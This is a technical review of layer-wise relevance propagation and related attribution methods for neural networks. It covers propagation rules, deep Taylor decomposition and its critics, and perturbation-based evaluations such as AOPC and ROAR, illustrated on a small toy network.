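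| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 3.33 | 11.67 | 0 | 15 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 3.03 | 1.97 | 0 | 5 |
| z-plus | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |

Every row has the same network, input and prediction, but LRP-0 ranks x₂ first and the z-plus rule ranks x₁ first. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2, so removing inputs does not show which ranking is right. All the rules assign zero relevance to the absent input.

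The gamma and z-plus rules are meant for layers whose inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. Pixels need a different rule, because many networks shift pixel values so that some are negative, and because a black pixel with the value zero would otherwise get no relevance. The zᴮ rule (B for "bounds") therefore compares each pixel with the lowest and highest values it could have, l and h. It replaces the contribution xw by

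xw − lw⁺ − hw⁻

For a black pixel with a weight of −2 and a possible range of 0 to 1, xw is 0 but the new expression is 2, so the pixel receives relevance for not being white. The flat rule, a cruder option for the lowest layers, divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs. It shows only which region feeds into a neuron, not what in that region mattered.

### Different rules for different layers

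Early applications used one rule throughout the network. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues still recommended trying the z-plus rule first for all hidden layers, with a special rule only for the pixels. They advised switching to α = 2, β = 1 if the heatmaps were too diffuse or the user wanted to see negative evidence. They had found that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, but that the z-plus rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

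They also recommended using a network with few fully connected layers, average pooling instead of max-pooling, and no positive biases, and suggested that anyone without such a network consider training one. This is reasonable for a researcher who can choose the model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, since an explanation of the new network may not apply to the old one.

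*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) explains why a single rule tends to fail in deep networks. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, the partial derivative times the input value. It therefore suffers from the same shattered gradients as SA, and its heatmaps become noisier with depth. The alpha-beta rule gives smooth heatmaps but barely distinguishes between classes. In the paper's example, a photograph of a dog and a cat, the rule highlighted the same areas for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat".

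This can happen in the toy network if we add a second class with the score g = h₁ − h₂ = 2. As long as both hidden neurons are active, x₁ cancels out and the score is 2x₂ + 3x₃, so LRP-0 gives (0, 2, 0). The two classes differ in how strongly h₂ counts against them, but the z-plus rule ignores the negative weight on h₂ and sends all the relevance through h₁, as it did for f. It gives (1.33, 0.67, 0), which has the same proportions as the heatmap for f but smaller values.

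By 2019, researchers had therefore begun to combine rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a version that uses the epsilon rule or LRP-0 for the fully connected layers near the output, where negative weights help to separate the classes. It uses the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, where noise would otherwise build up, and the flat rule or the zᴮ rule for the input. In the toy network, using LRP-0 for the upper layer and the z-plus rule for the lower one gives (3, 2, 0) for f and (1, 1, 0) for g, so the heatmaps of the two classes differ again.

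Until then, the case for combining rules had rested on how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it by measuring how much of the positive relevance falls inside the box annotators drew around the object. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, and about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs with CaffeNet. Because relevance can easily fall inside a box that fills most of the image, they also computed a weighted score, which divides the share of relevance inside the box by the box's share of the image. A heatmap that assigns equal positive relevance to every pixel scores 1.

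| Rules | Pascal VOC, weighted score | ImageNet, weighted score | ImageNet, share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, with α = 2, β = 1 and the flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| Combined, with z-plus and no flat rule | 2.66 | 1.70 | 69.0% |
| α = 2, β = 1 everywhere | 1.84 | 1.70 | 70.6% |
| z-plus everywhere | 1.49 | 1.61 | 69.9% |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 | 63.2% |
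| All pixels equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.7% |

On Pascal VOC, every combination of rules beat every rule used alone by a wide margin. Images in this dataset often show objects of several classes, so a rule that highlights all of them scores lower. LRP-0 ranked just below the combinations on Pascal VOC but last on ImageNet, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to the greater depth of VGG-16.

On ImageNet the advantage is less clear than their conclusion suggests. The best combination led on both measures, but the one with the z-plus rule only tied on the weighted score with using α = 2, β = 1 in every layer. It also put a slightly smaller share of relevance inside the box than either alpha-beta setting alone. Most ImageNet photographs in the test had one labelled object, often a large one, so separating classes mattered less.

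The test also assumes that the networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with the average colour. For the same covered area, covering the object lowered the class score more, so the assumption holds on average, though it may fail for individual images. A heatmap that highlighted a whole dog would also score perfectly even if the network had used only the ears. The measurements are good evidence that combined rules tell objects apart better, but weaker evidence that they are more faithful.

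Combining rules has since become common, though the choice of rules varies. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and the zᴮ rule near the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) applies the version of Kohlbrenner and colleagues to geoscience, with and without the flat rule in the lowest layers. The main software packages are the LRP Toolbox, iNNvestigate and Zennit. Zennit includes ready-made combinations such as "EpsilonPlusFlat". TU Berlin (2019) offers a tutorial with code.

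The recipe doesn't suit every network. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule alone worked well in a convolutional network for text. For a network that answers questions about images, the z-plus rule alone did better than a combination of rules. They suggest the z-plus rule as a default for unfamiliar ReLU networks, partly because it has no parameters.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) found the opposite when it compared four rules on graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes connected by links, such as genes that interact. The data were artificial, so the nodes that determined the label (the true nodes) were known. When these nodes formed a structure such as a hub or a pathway, the network classified every test case correctly. The epsilon and gamma rules then always ranked a true node first and put 93 to 98%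 of the relevance on true nodes, while the alpha-beta and z-plus rules did consistently worse on the same networks. When the signal was sparse, all four rules put only 17 to 23% of the relevance on true nodes. The network's accuracy was also lower, at about 80%, so some of the misplaced relevance may reflect what the network had learned rather than a fault in the rules.

No rule works best everywhere, so Montavon and colleagues and Samek and colleagues both advise trying several and keeping the one that does best on a quantitative test, such as removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the class score falls. This is practical, but it weakens later comparisons that use the same test. LRP offers a choice of rule and parameters at every layer, so a version selected for its test result has an advantage over SA. A fair comparison would choose the rules on one set of images and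 measure the result on another, preferably with a different test as well.

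## What justifies the propagation rules

Conservation cannot justify a propagation rule, because even a heatmap that assigns the whole class score to the first pixel satisfies it. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) admitted that the choice among the early LRP rules had been mostly heuristic. They tried to derive rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one.

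### Root points

Bach and colleagues had already described how to decompose a class score this way. They expand the function around a second input x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the first term is zero. The other terms, one per input, then add up to roughly f(x) and can serve as relevances. For a yes-or-no classifier, they show how each input moved the output from undecided to the final answer. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. The ideal root point is the same photograph with the building blurred away. The trees and the sky are the same in both pictures, so they get no relevance.

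The explanation depends heavily on the choice of root point. The toy network has a gradient of (1, 3, 6) at x = (2, 1, 0) and a score of 5. The origin is a root, and the gradient stays the same all the way there, so the relevances are (1·2, 3·1, 6·0) = (2, 3, 0), as under LRP-0. But the root nearest to x is about (1.89, 0.67, −0.65), and it yields (0.11, 0.98, 3.91). These relevances also add up to 5, but they have the same proportions as the SA scores, with 78% for the absent third input. This is because the shortest way to a root follows the gradient, so each difference xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is proportional to the derivative, and multiplying the two gives a relevance proportional to the derivative's square. One can reject this root as an impossible image if the inputs are pixels that cannot be negative, but the mathematics alone doesn't exclude it.

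Good roots are also hard to find for a deep network. Finding the nearest one requires a step-by-step search that is slow and may get stuck. Bach and colleagues suggest a faster method, taking another image with the opposite prediction and looking for the zero on the straight line between the two. This always works for a continuous classifier, but the result is a blend of two images rather than a picture with the object removed. A very close root can be just as unhelpful, since imperceptible changes can reverse a network's prediction.

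Montavon and colleagues tried the search on a small network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They accepted the nearest point where the score fell below a tenth of its original value. The relevances still left a large part of the score unaccounted for. For the photo classifiers CaffeNet and GoogleNet, the search required too much computation to run.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

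Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. Suppose that a ReLU neuron's relevance equals its activation, as it does if the class score is simply the sum of the hidden neurons:

R = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b), with b ≤ 0

If the neuron is active, its roots are the points at which the weighted sum plus the bias is zero. To reach one, we start at the actual inputs a and move against some direction v until the sum has fallen by R:

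ãⱼ = aⱼ − t·vⱼ, where t = R / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ

The derivative with respect to aⱼ is wⱼ, so the Taylor term for input j is

Rⱼ = wⱼ(aⱼ − ãⱼ) = (vⱼwⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ) · R

These terms always add up to R. The direction v determines how they divide it, so each choice of direction produces a propagation rule.

In hidden layers, the inputs are activations of other ReLU neurons, so they cannot be negative. Montavon and colleagues therefore lower only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same percentage, and leave the others unchanged. Setting vⱼ = aⱼ for positive weights and vⱼ = 0 for negative ones turns the formula into the z-plus rule. The path stays within the permitted range, and it always reaches a root because a neuron with no positive contributions and no positive bias cannot be active.

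Pixels have a lowest value l and a highest value h. The path moves pixels with positive weights towards l, so vⱼ is xⱼ − l for them, and pixels with negative weights towards h, so vⱼ is xⱼ − h. The product vⱼwⱼ is then xⱼwⱼ − lwⱼ⁺ − hwⱼ⁻, which is the expression in the zᴮ rule for the first layer. For inputs that can be any real number, Montavon and colleagues use the nearest root, with v = w. They call the result the w² rule because it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

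The toy network's second hidden neuron, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the differences. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, its activation is 1. The table's zᴮ results are based on an assumed input range of 0 to 2.

| Rule | Path to the root | Root | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | shrink all inputs by the same percentage | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| z-plus | lower only x₁ | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
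| zᴮ | lower x₁ and raise x₂ | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| w² | take the shortest path | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under LRP-0, x₂ is measured relative to zero and counts as evidence against activation. The zᴮ rule instead measures how far x₂ falls below its highest possible value and assigns positive relevance for that difference.

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above as well as on its own activation. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues assume it has the form Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is positive and constant. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by cₖ then gives another ReLU neuron whose output is Rₖ. The same derivation applies to this neuron, and cₖ cancels out of the shares. After the z-plus rule, the relevance in the layer below again has this form, though its factor cⱼ is only approximately constant, so the derivation extends to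 the whole network only as an approximation. Montavon and colleagues argue that aⱼ affects cⱼ very little because the effect is diluted in two nested sums.

The derivation requires the z-plus rule in every layer except the first and does not allow positive biases. CaffeNet and GoogleNet have positive biases, so Montavon and colleagues treated these as extra neurons that can receive relevance. The resulting heatmaps covered whole objects and looked similar for both networks. In the supplement, they report that the older, hand-tuned LRP rules produced sharper heatmaps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. However, the older rules were less stable than the derived ones, since their best parameters differed between networks.

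### When LRP is gradient × input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that LRP-0 equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues say that Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) also proved this in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

The proof works down from the output, starting with a network without biases. Suppose that every neuron k in some layer has the relevance Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. For an active neuron, the sum zₖ in the denominator of LRP-0 is the same number as the activation aₖ, so it cancels:

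Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The sums include only active neurons, because inactive ones have zero relevance. The last step is the chain rule, as used in backpropagation. The statement therefore holds one layer further down, and repeating the argument down to the input gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the toy network, this gives (2·1, 1·3, 0·6) = (2, 3, 0), the same scores as the step-by-step calculation.

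The proof also works with biases if the denominator includes them.

Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. The epsilon rule with a very small ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio σ(z)/z replaces the slope of σ at each neuron. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For the tanh function, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is still sensible. But a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. In their experiments, the epsilon rule failed on sigmoid networks and concentrated the relevance on a few inputs.

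The equivalence means that SA and LRP-0 use the same derivatives, so noise in the derivatives also affects LRP-0. The two methods still measure different things because LRP-0 multiplies the derivatives by the input. This removes the absent x₃ from the toy explanation and, in a network without biases, makes the scores add up to the class score.

The z-plus, alpha-beta and gamma rules differ from gradient × input because they treat positive and negative contributions differently. In Montavon and colleagues' small network that computes the larger of two inputs, gradient × input changes abruptly where the inputs are equal, while the z-plus scores change smoothly and are split about evenly between the two inputs at that point.

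The drawback of this stability is that the scores now depend on how the network is wired. For example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) equals x₁ when the inputs are not negative. At (1, 1), LRP-0 correctly gives x₂ no relevance. The z-plus rule sends all the relevance through the neuron with the positive weight and splits it evenly between the two inputs, so x₂ gets half even though it does not affect the output.

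### Reference points in other methods

LRP-0 in effect compares each input with zero, while the z-plus rule compares each neuron's inputs with a root point specific to that neuron. Several other methods require the user to choose one reference for the whole network.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, then divides the difference between the two outputs layer by layer. This can explain effects that a gradient misses. In an example by Shrikumar and colleagues, the gradient is zero because a ReLU is inactive on the actual input. The ReLU is active on the reference input, where the output is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and DeepLIFT divides this difference of 0.4 between the network's inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents a later version that can also treat positive and negative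 contributions separately. With a reference of zero, the original version gives the same scores as LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference x̃ to the input x and multiplies it by x − x̃. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃), and x̃ need not be a root of f. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the method as a smoother gradient × input. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the input x = 2 gets a score of 1, whereas SA gives it zero. Unlike the z-plus rule, the method depends only on the function and the reference, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores for the same reference.

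An input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect on the score when the inputs are added to the reference one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the toy network with a reference of zero, x₁ and x₂ each add 2 to the score if they come before the other and 3 if they come after it. The Shapley values are therefore (2.5, 2.5, 0), whereas LRP-0, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give (2, 3, 0). Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a particular set of four axioms, but calculating them exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every input. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) presents DeepLIFT as an efficient approximation.

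### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that no comparable axioms single out deep Taylor decomposition. They asked why z-plus heatmaps hardly depend on a network's upper layers and concluded that the theory constrains the propagation rules too little to exclude this behaviour.

They start from the fact that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region, so deep Taylor decomposition is still subject to the restriction that makes roots hard to find for the whole network.

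Sixt and Landgraf then distinguish two cases. If the root stays fixed while the input moves within its region, the relevances reduce to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root, apart from a constant term. Such an explanation is no more stable than gradient × input. If the root moves with the input, as it does under the z-plus rule, the relevance also depends on how the root moves. The theory barely restricts this movement, so someone could choose a movement that produces almost any heatmap.

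Even a single neuron leaves much freedom in choosing the root. Any point with x₁ = x₂ is a root of h₂, including (5, 5), which yields relevances of −3 and 4. These add up to 1, and the root contains no negative activation. It is far from the actual input (2, 1), but the z-plus rule doesn't use the nearest root either. It uses (1, 1), although the nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), lies in the permitted range. Montavon and colleagues restrict the search to a particular path because the nearest permitted root is hard to find in general. This practical reason doesn't show that the resulting relevances are right.

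The roots may also be states that the network can never reach. At the output of the toy network, the z-plus rule lowers h₁ from 3 to 0.5 and leaves h₂ at 1. If inputs cannot be negative, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ is never smaller than h₂, so no input produces this state.

Sixt and Landgraf also computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. Under every rule they tested, some roots lay outside the input's linear region, and some gave the same output as the input. One such network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but because it was untrained, we can't infer from this experiment how large the errors are in a network that someone would want to explain.

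Two points can be made in defence of the derivation. Montavon and colleagues presented the constancy of cₖ as an approximation, not a theorem. And although the framework would permit almost any heatmap, the z-plus rule is a definite choice that leaves nothing to adjust for each image. Neither point answers the main objection, that the theory doesn't explain why this choice is correct. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), which Montavon and Müller co-wrote, still cites deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical justification of LRP.

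### Two new foundations in 2026

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, replace the Taylor expansion with an optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow from the output down to the inputs, and conservation as the constraint that whatever enters a neuron must leave it. Among all flows that satisfy this constraint, they choose the one closest to a reference, which specifies what fraction of its relevance each neuron should send to each of its inputs. They measure closeness by relative entropy:

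D = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the fraction in the reference and pⱼ the fraction in the flow. D is zero only if the two agree for every input.

Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one conserving flow has zero relative entropy to the reference. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, this flow is the z-plus rule. Other references yield the alpha-beta rule and LRP-0, although LRP-0 requires an extended definition of entropy because its fractions can be negative. Their framework also covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to one of several subnetworks, and other networks whose output can jump, leaving no gradient at the jump.

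The proof shows that each rule is the unique solution of a stated problem, but the reference used in that problem already contains the rule. At h₁ in the toy network, the positive contributions are 2 and 1, so the reference fractions are 2/3 and 1/3. Relative entropy is zero only if the flow uses exactly these fractions, which is the z-plus rule. The proof therefore gives no independent reason to think that relevance should follow positive contributions.

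The framework is more useful when it leads to new rules. Gibaru and Nyiri also measure the distance from the reference over all connections together instead of neuron by neuron. The closest conserving flow then has no simple formula, so an iterative algorithm has to find it. In another new rule, very active neurons send most of their relevance to the inputs that excite them, while less active neurons send more of it to the inputs that inhibit them. This rule did best in a test of faithfulness on the image classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny. That is surprising because the rule can give positive relevance to an input that inhibited a neuron, a fault that Bach and colleagues' first counterexample illustrated.

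Their measurements on VGG-16 also confirm that LRP-0 is less stable than rules that depart from the gradient. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

Xiong and colleagues instead start by asking what the relevance of a group of neurons in several layers should mean. Their basic unit is a walk, a path through the network that visits one neuron in each layer. They require the relevances of all walks to add up to 1, and the relevance of a set of walks to be the sum of its members' relevances. These are the rules of probability, except that relevance can be negative. A neuron's relevance is therefore the sum of the relevances of all walks through it, and the relevance of any set of neurons can be compared across layers.

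The toy network has four walks with non-zero relevance under LRP-0. Dividing their relevances by the class score of 5 gives:

| | through h₁ | through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The totals are the ordinary LRP-0 scores as shares of the output, but the table also shows that x₁ supports the class through one neuron and opposes it through the other. As in probability theory, dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives the proportion of x₁'s relevance that passes through h₁. This proportion is 2, or 200%, so the analogy with probability has limits when some relevance is negative.

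The framework assumes a network in which all inputs enter at the bottom and no connection skips a layer. Xiong and colleagues show how to convert other architectures into this form, for instance by copying a value through the layers it would skip. They also show that, under mild conditions, existing LRP algorithms compute relevances of this kind, up to a constant factor. But their axioms do not determine the relevance of an individual walk. Under the z-plus rule, the walks from x₁ and x₂ through h₁ get relevances of 0.67 and 0.33, and those through h₂ get 0. This assignment and the one in the table both satisfy the axioms, so choosing between the two rules requires another criterion.

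## Image classifiers and the perturbation test

No theory determines which heatmap is right, so researchers have mostly compared SA and LRP by experiment. In the most common experiment, the perturbation test, they remove the inputs that a heatmap ranks highest and record how far the class score falls. The score should fall quickly if the network relied on those inputs.

### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

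Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test, called pixel flipping, in the paper that introduced LRP. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLU neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Pixel values ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, with few in between, so changing a pixel's sign turned white into black and vice versa. Blank areas could also receive relevance under LRP-0, the rule they used, because white pixels were not zero.

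Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance first made the score of the correct class fall fast, and eventually the network predicted another digit. The score fell much more slowly when the flipping started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. Flipping only blank pixels with high relevance also made the score fall fast and turned 3s into 8s, so the network had used the empty space as evidence.

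Bach and colleagues tested negative relevance in a similar way. They explained images of a 3 with respect to the class "8" and flipped the pixels that counted most against an 8. After enough flips, the network classified the images as 8s. Turning 4s into 9s worked less well, because the flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

These experiments compare different orders taken from LRP's own heatmaps, so they show that the heatmaps contain information about the network, but not that LRP is better than SA. Bach and colleagues concede that digits favour their method somewhat, because the task is easy to learn and people and networks probably look for similar features. A pixel in a photograph, unlike one in a digit, has no natural opposite. They point out that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or the fur of a koala.

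### Region perturbation and AOPC

Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs in 2015. Their procedure, region perturbation, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace all pixels in the highest-ranked region with random values and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue for L steps.

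The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the class score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A large AOPC means the score fell early.

AOPC depends only on the order of the regions. Doubling the relevance of the top region or adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. The test therefore can't show whether relevance adds up to the class score, or whether a region with twice the relevance mattered twice as much. Samek and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the test doesn't favor LRP for conserving relevance.

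The perturbation test used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which contains ImageNet photographs of objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes. CaffeNet classified the objects, and a network trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes. Each step replaced a region of 9 by 9 pixels with random values from a uniform distribution, and 100 steps replaced 15.7% of the image. The process was repeated ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The test used random values so that a region would count as relevant only if the score falls when its content is replaced in arbitrary ways.

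### LRP, deconvolution and SA on photographs

Besides SA and LRP, the comparison included deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus that also sends a signal backwards through the network. The two backward passes of SA and deconvolution differ at the ReLU, where SA passes the signal if the neuron was active during the prediction, and deconvolution passes it if the signal itself is positive. Deconvolution uses the image only in pooling layers, which record where the largest activation was. In the toy network with f = 2h₁ − h₂, it drops the negative signal to h₂ and sends 2 to h₁, which gives the inputs scores of (2, 2, 6) whatever their values. Samek and colleagues show the same fault in a digit classifier without pooling layers, where LRP heatmaps followed slight rotations of a digit and deconvolution heatmaps did not.

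LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then SA. On SUN397, SA did worse than a random order. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1. Samek and colleagues took these settings from the original LRP paper without tuning them, so LRP's lead did not come from choosing settings to suit the test.

They argue that SA did poorly mainly because a gradient gives the particular direction in which to change the pixels, while the test replaces pixels with arbitrary values. They also argue that the gradient's abrupt jumps make it better at capturing local details than whole objects.

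Samek and colleagues offer a further reason for SA's result on SUN397. With the same classifier, SA did better than a random order on MIT Places, at least in the first steps. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, so SUN397 images were less like its training data, and its derivatives may mean little in regions where it had no training examples. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. It also raises a problem for the test itself, because every patch of random noise makes an image less like the training data.

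They also measured how well the heatmaps compress, on the view that a good heatmap highlights what is relevant and little else.

| Average file size | SA | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 177–183 KB | 164–167 KB | 154–155 KB |
| JPEG | 22–25 KB | 18–20 KB | 13–14 KB |

The order is the same as for AOPC, but file size is much weaker evidence. A blank heatmap would compress best, and if a network relied on many scattered details, a faithful heatmap would need a large file.

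In 2017, Samek and colleagues repeated the comparison of SA and LRP with GoogleNet, a deeper network, again on 5,040 ILSVRC2012 images. The class score fell much faster when they replaced patches in LRP's order than in SA's. In one example, a photograph of a volcano, LRP highlighted the shape of the mountain, while SA also gave high scores to the sky. In another, of a coffee cup, LRP highlighted the cup's elliptical shape, and the SA heatmap was much noisier. They conclude that LRP is better both subjectively and objectively. LRP also did better in the same paper's version of the test that deletes words.

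Researchers soon also used the test to choose between LRP rules. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) reports the area under the curve, where lower is better. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 scored 35.47 and the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 scored 53.82. The epsilon rule had also led slightly in 2015, but its advantage may not carry over to deeper networks, where Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the closely related LRP-0 did poorly.

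### AOPC on the toy network

The toy network shows how much depends on the replacement value. For the input (2, 1, 0), the class score is 5. SA ranks the inputs x₃, x₂, x₁, while LRP-0 ranks them x₂, x₁, x₃. If we remove inputs by setting them to zero, the score develops as follows:

| Order | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA: x₃, x₂, x₁ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
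| LRP-0: x₂, x₁, x₃ | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |

The first step in SA's order has no effect because that input is already zero. Its AOPC is the lowest possible, below the average of 2.67 over all six orders. So an attribution can describe the derivatives perfectly and still do worse than chance in this test. LRP-0 and the z-plus rule, which puts x₁ first, both reach the highest possible value, so the test doesn't distinguish between these two rules here.

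If we instead replace the third input with 1, the score rises from 5 to 11. SA was right that the network is very sensitive to x₃, but AOPC counts a rise as a failure. With −1 as the replacement value, changing x₃ lowers the score from 5 to −1, and SA wins:

| Replacement value | AOPC in the SA order | AOPC in the LRP-0 order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 1 | −4.25 | −1 |
| −1 | 4.75 | 4 |

In a linear model, replacing input i with the value c lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − c). If c is zero, the score drops by wᵢxᵢ, which is the relevance LRP-0 assigns to that input. Because LRP-0 and removal by zero both use zero as the reference point, no other method can beat LRP-0 on this test in a linear model. Samek and colleagues used random values instead of zeros, which makes the advantage less direct but may not remove it, because many photo classifiers shift pixel values so that zero is a medium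 colour, and uniform noise also averages out to a medium colour.

### Images unlike the training data

The most common objection to the test is that its altered images are unlike any in the training data. The score may fall because a relevant region is missing or because the network was not trained on photographs full of noisy squares.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks that they trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use it. Samek and colleagues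 replaced only 15.7% of each image, so the effect was probably smaller in their experiments, though they did not measure it.

Even when every method in a comparison replaces the same number of pixels, the pattern of those pixels also affects the result. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random removal among the attribution methods to show that isolated missing pixels can lower the score regardless of the information they carried. SA tends to produce scattered dots and LRP more connected areas, so removing single pixels damages the image differently for each method. Removing whole patches, as Samek and colleagues did, reduces this difference.

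The score can also fall quickly because small changes mislead the network without removing what is in the picture. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, ran the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and filled the gaps with colours from their surroundings. Integrated gradients made the score fall by far the fastest at first and would have ranked best on the first few steps alone, but then the curve levelled off. The review attributes this pattern to such misleading changes, known as adversarial examples. LRP did not have this problem.

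Random removal at least provides a lower reference for such results. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends adding an upper reference, found by a brute-force search for the pixels whose removal lowers the score most. This shows how much a method could still improve, but the search uses the same unfamiliar images, so the objection still applies.

### Retraining after removal

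Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, a procedure they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a network from scratch on the modified images. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels can't have contained much information that the remaining ones lack.

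They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

They then tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. These are some of the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, where a lower accuracy means a better ranking:

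| Order of removal | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter, which ignores the network | 65.94% |
| Gradient with its sign | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Squared gradient, averaged over 15 noisy copies | 11.09% |

The gradient therefore did worse than chance, but Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, which puts strongly negative derivatives last, whereas SA ignores the sign. When they squared the gradient, which gives the same order as SA, it did slightly better than chance. They did not test LRP, so ROAR provides no comparison between the two methods.

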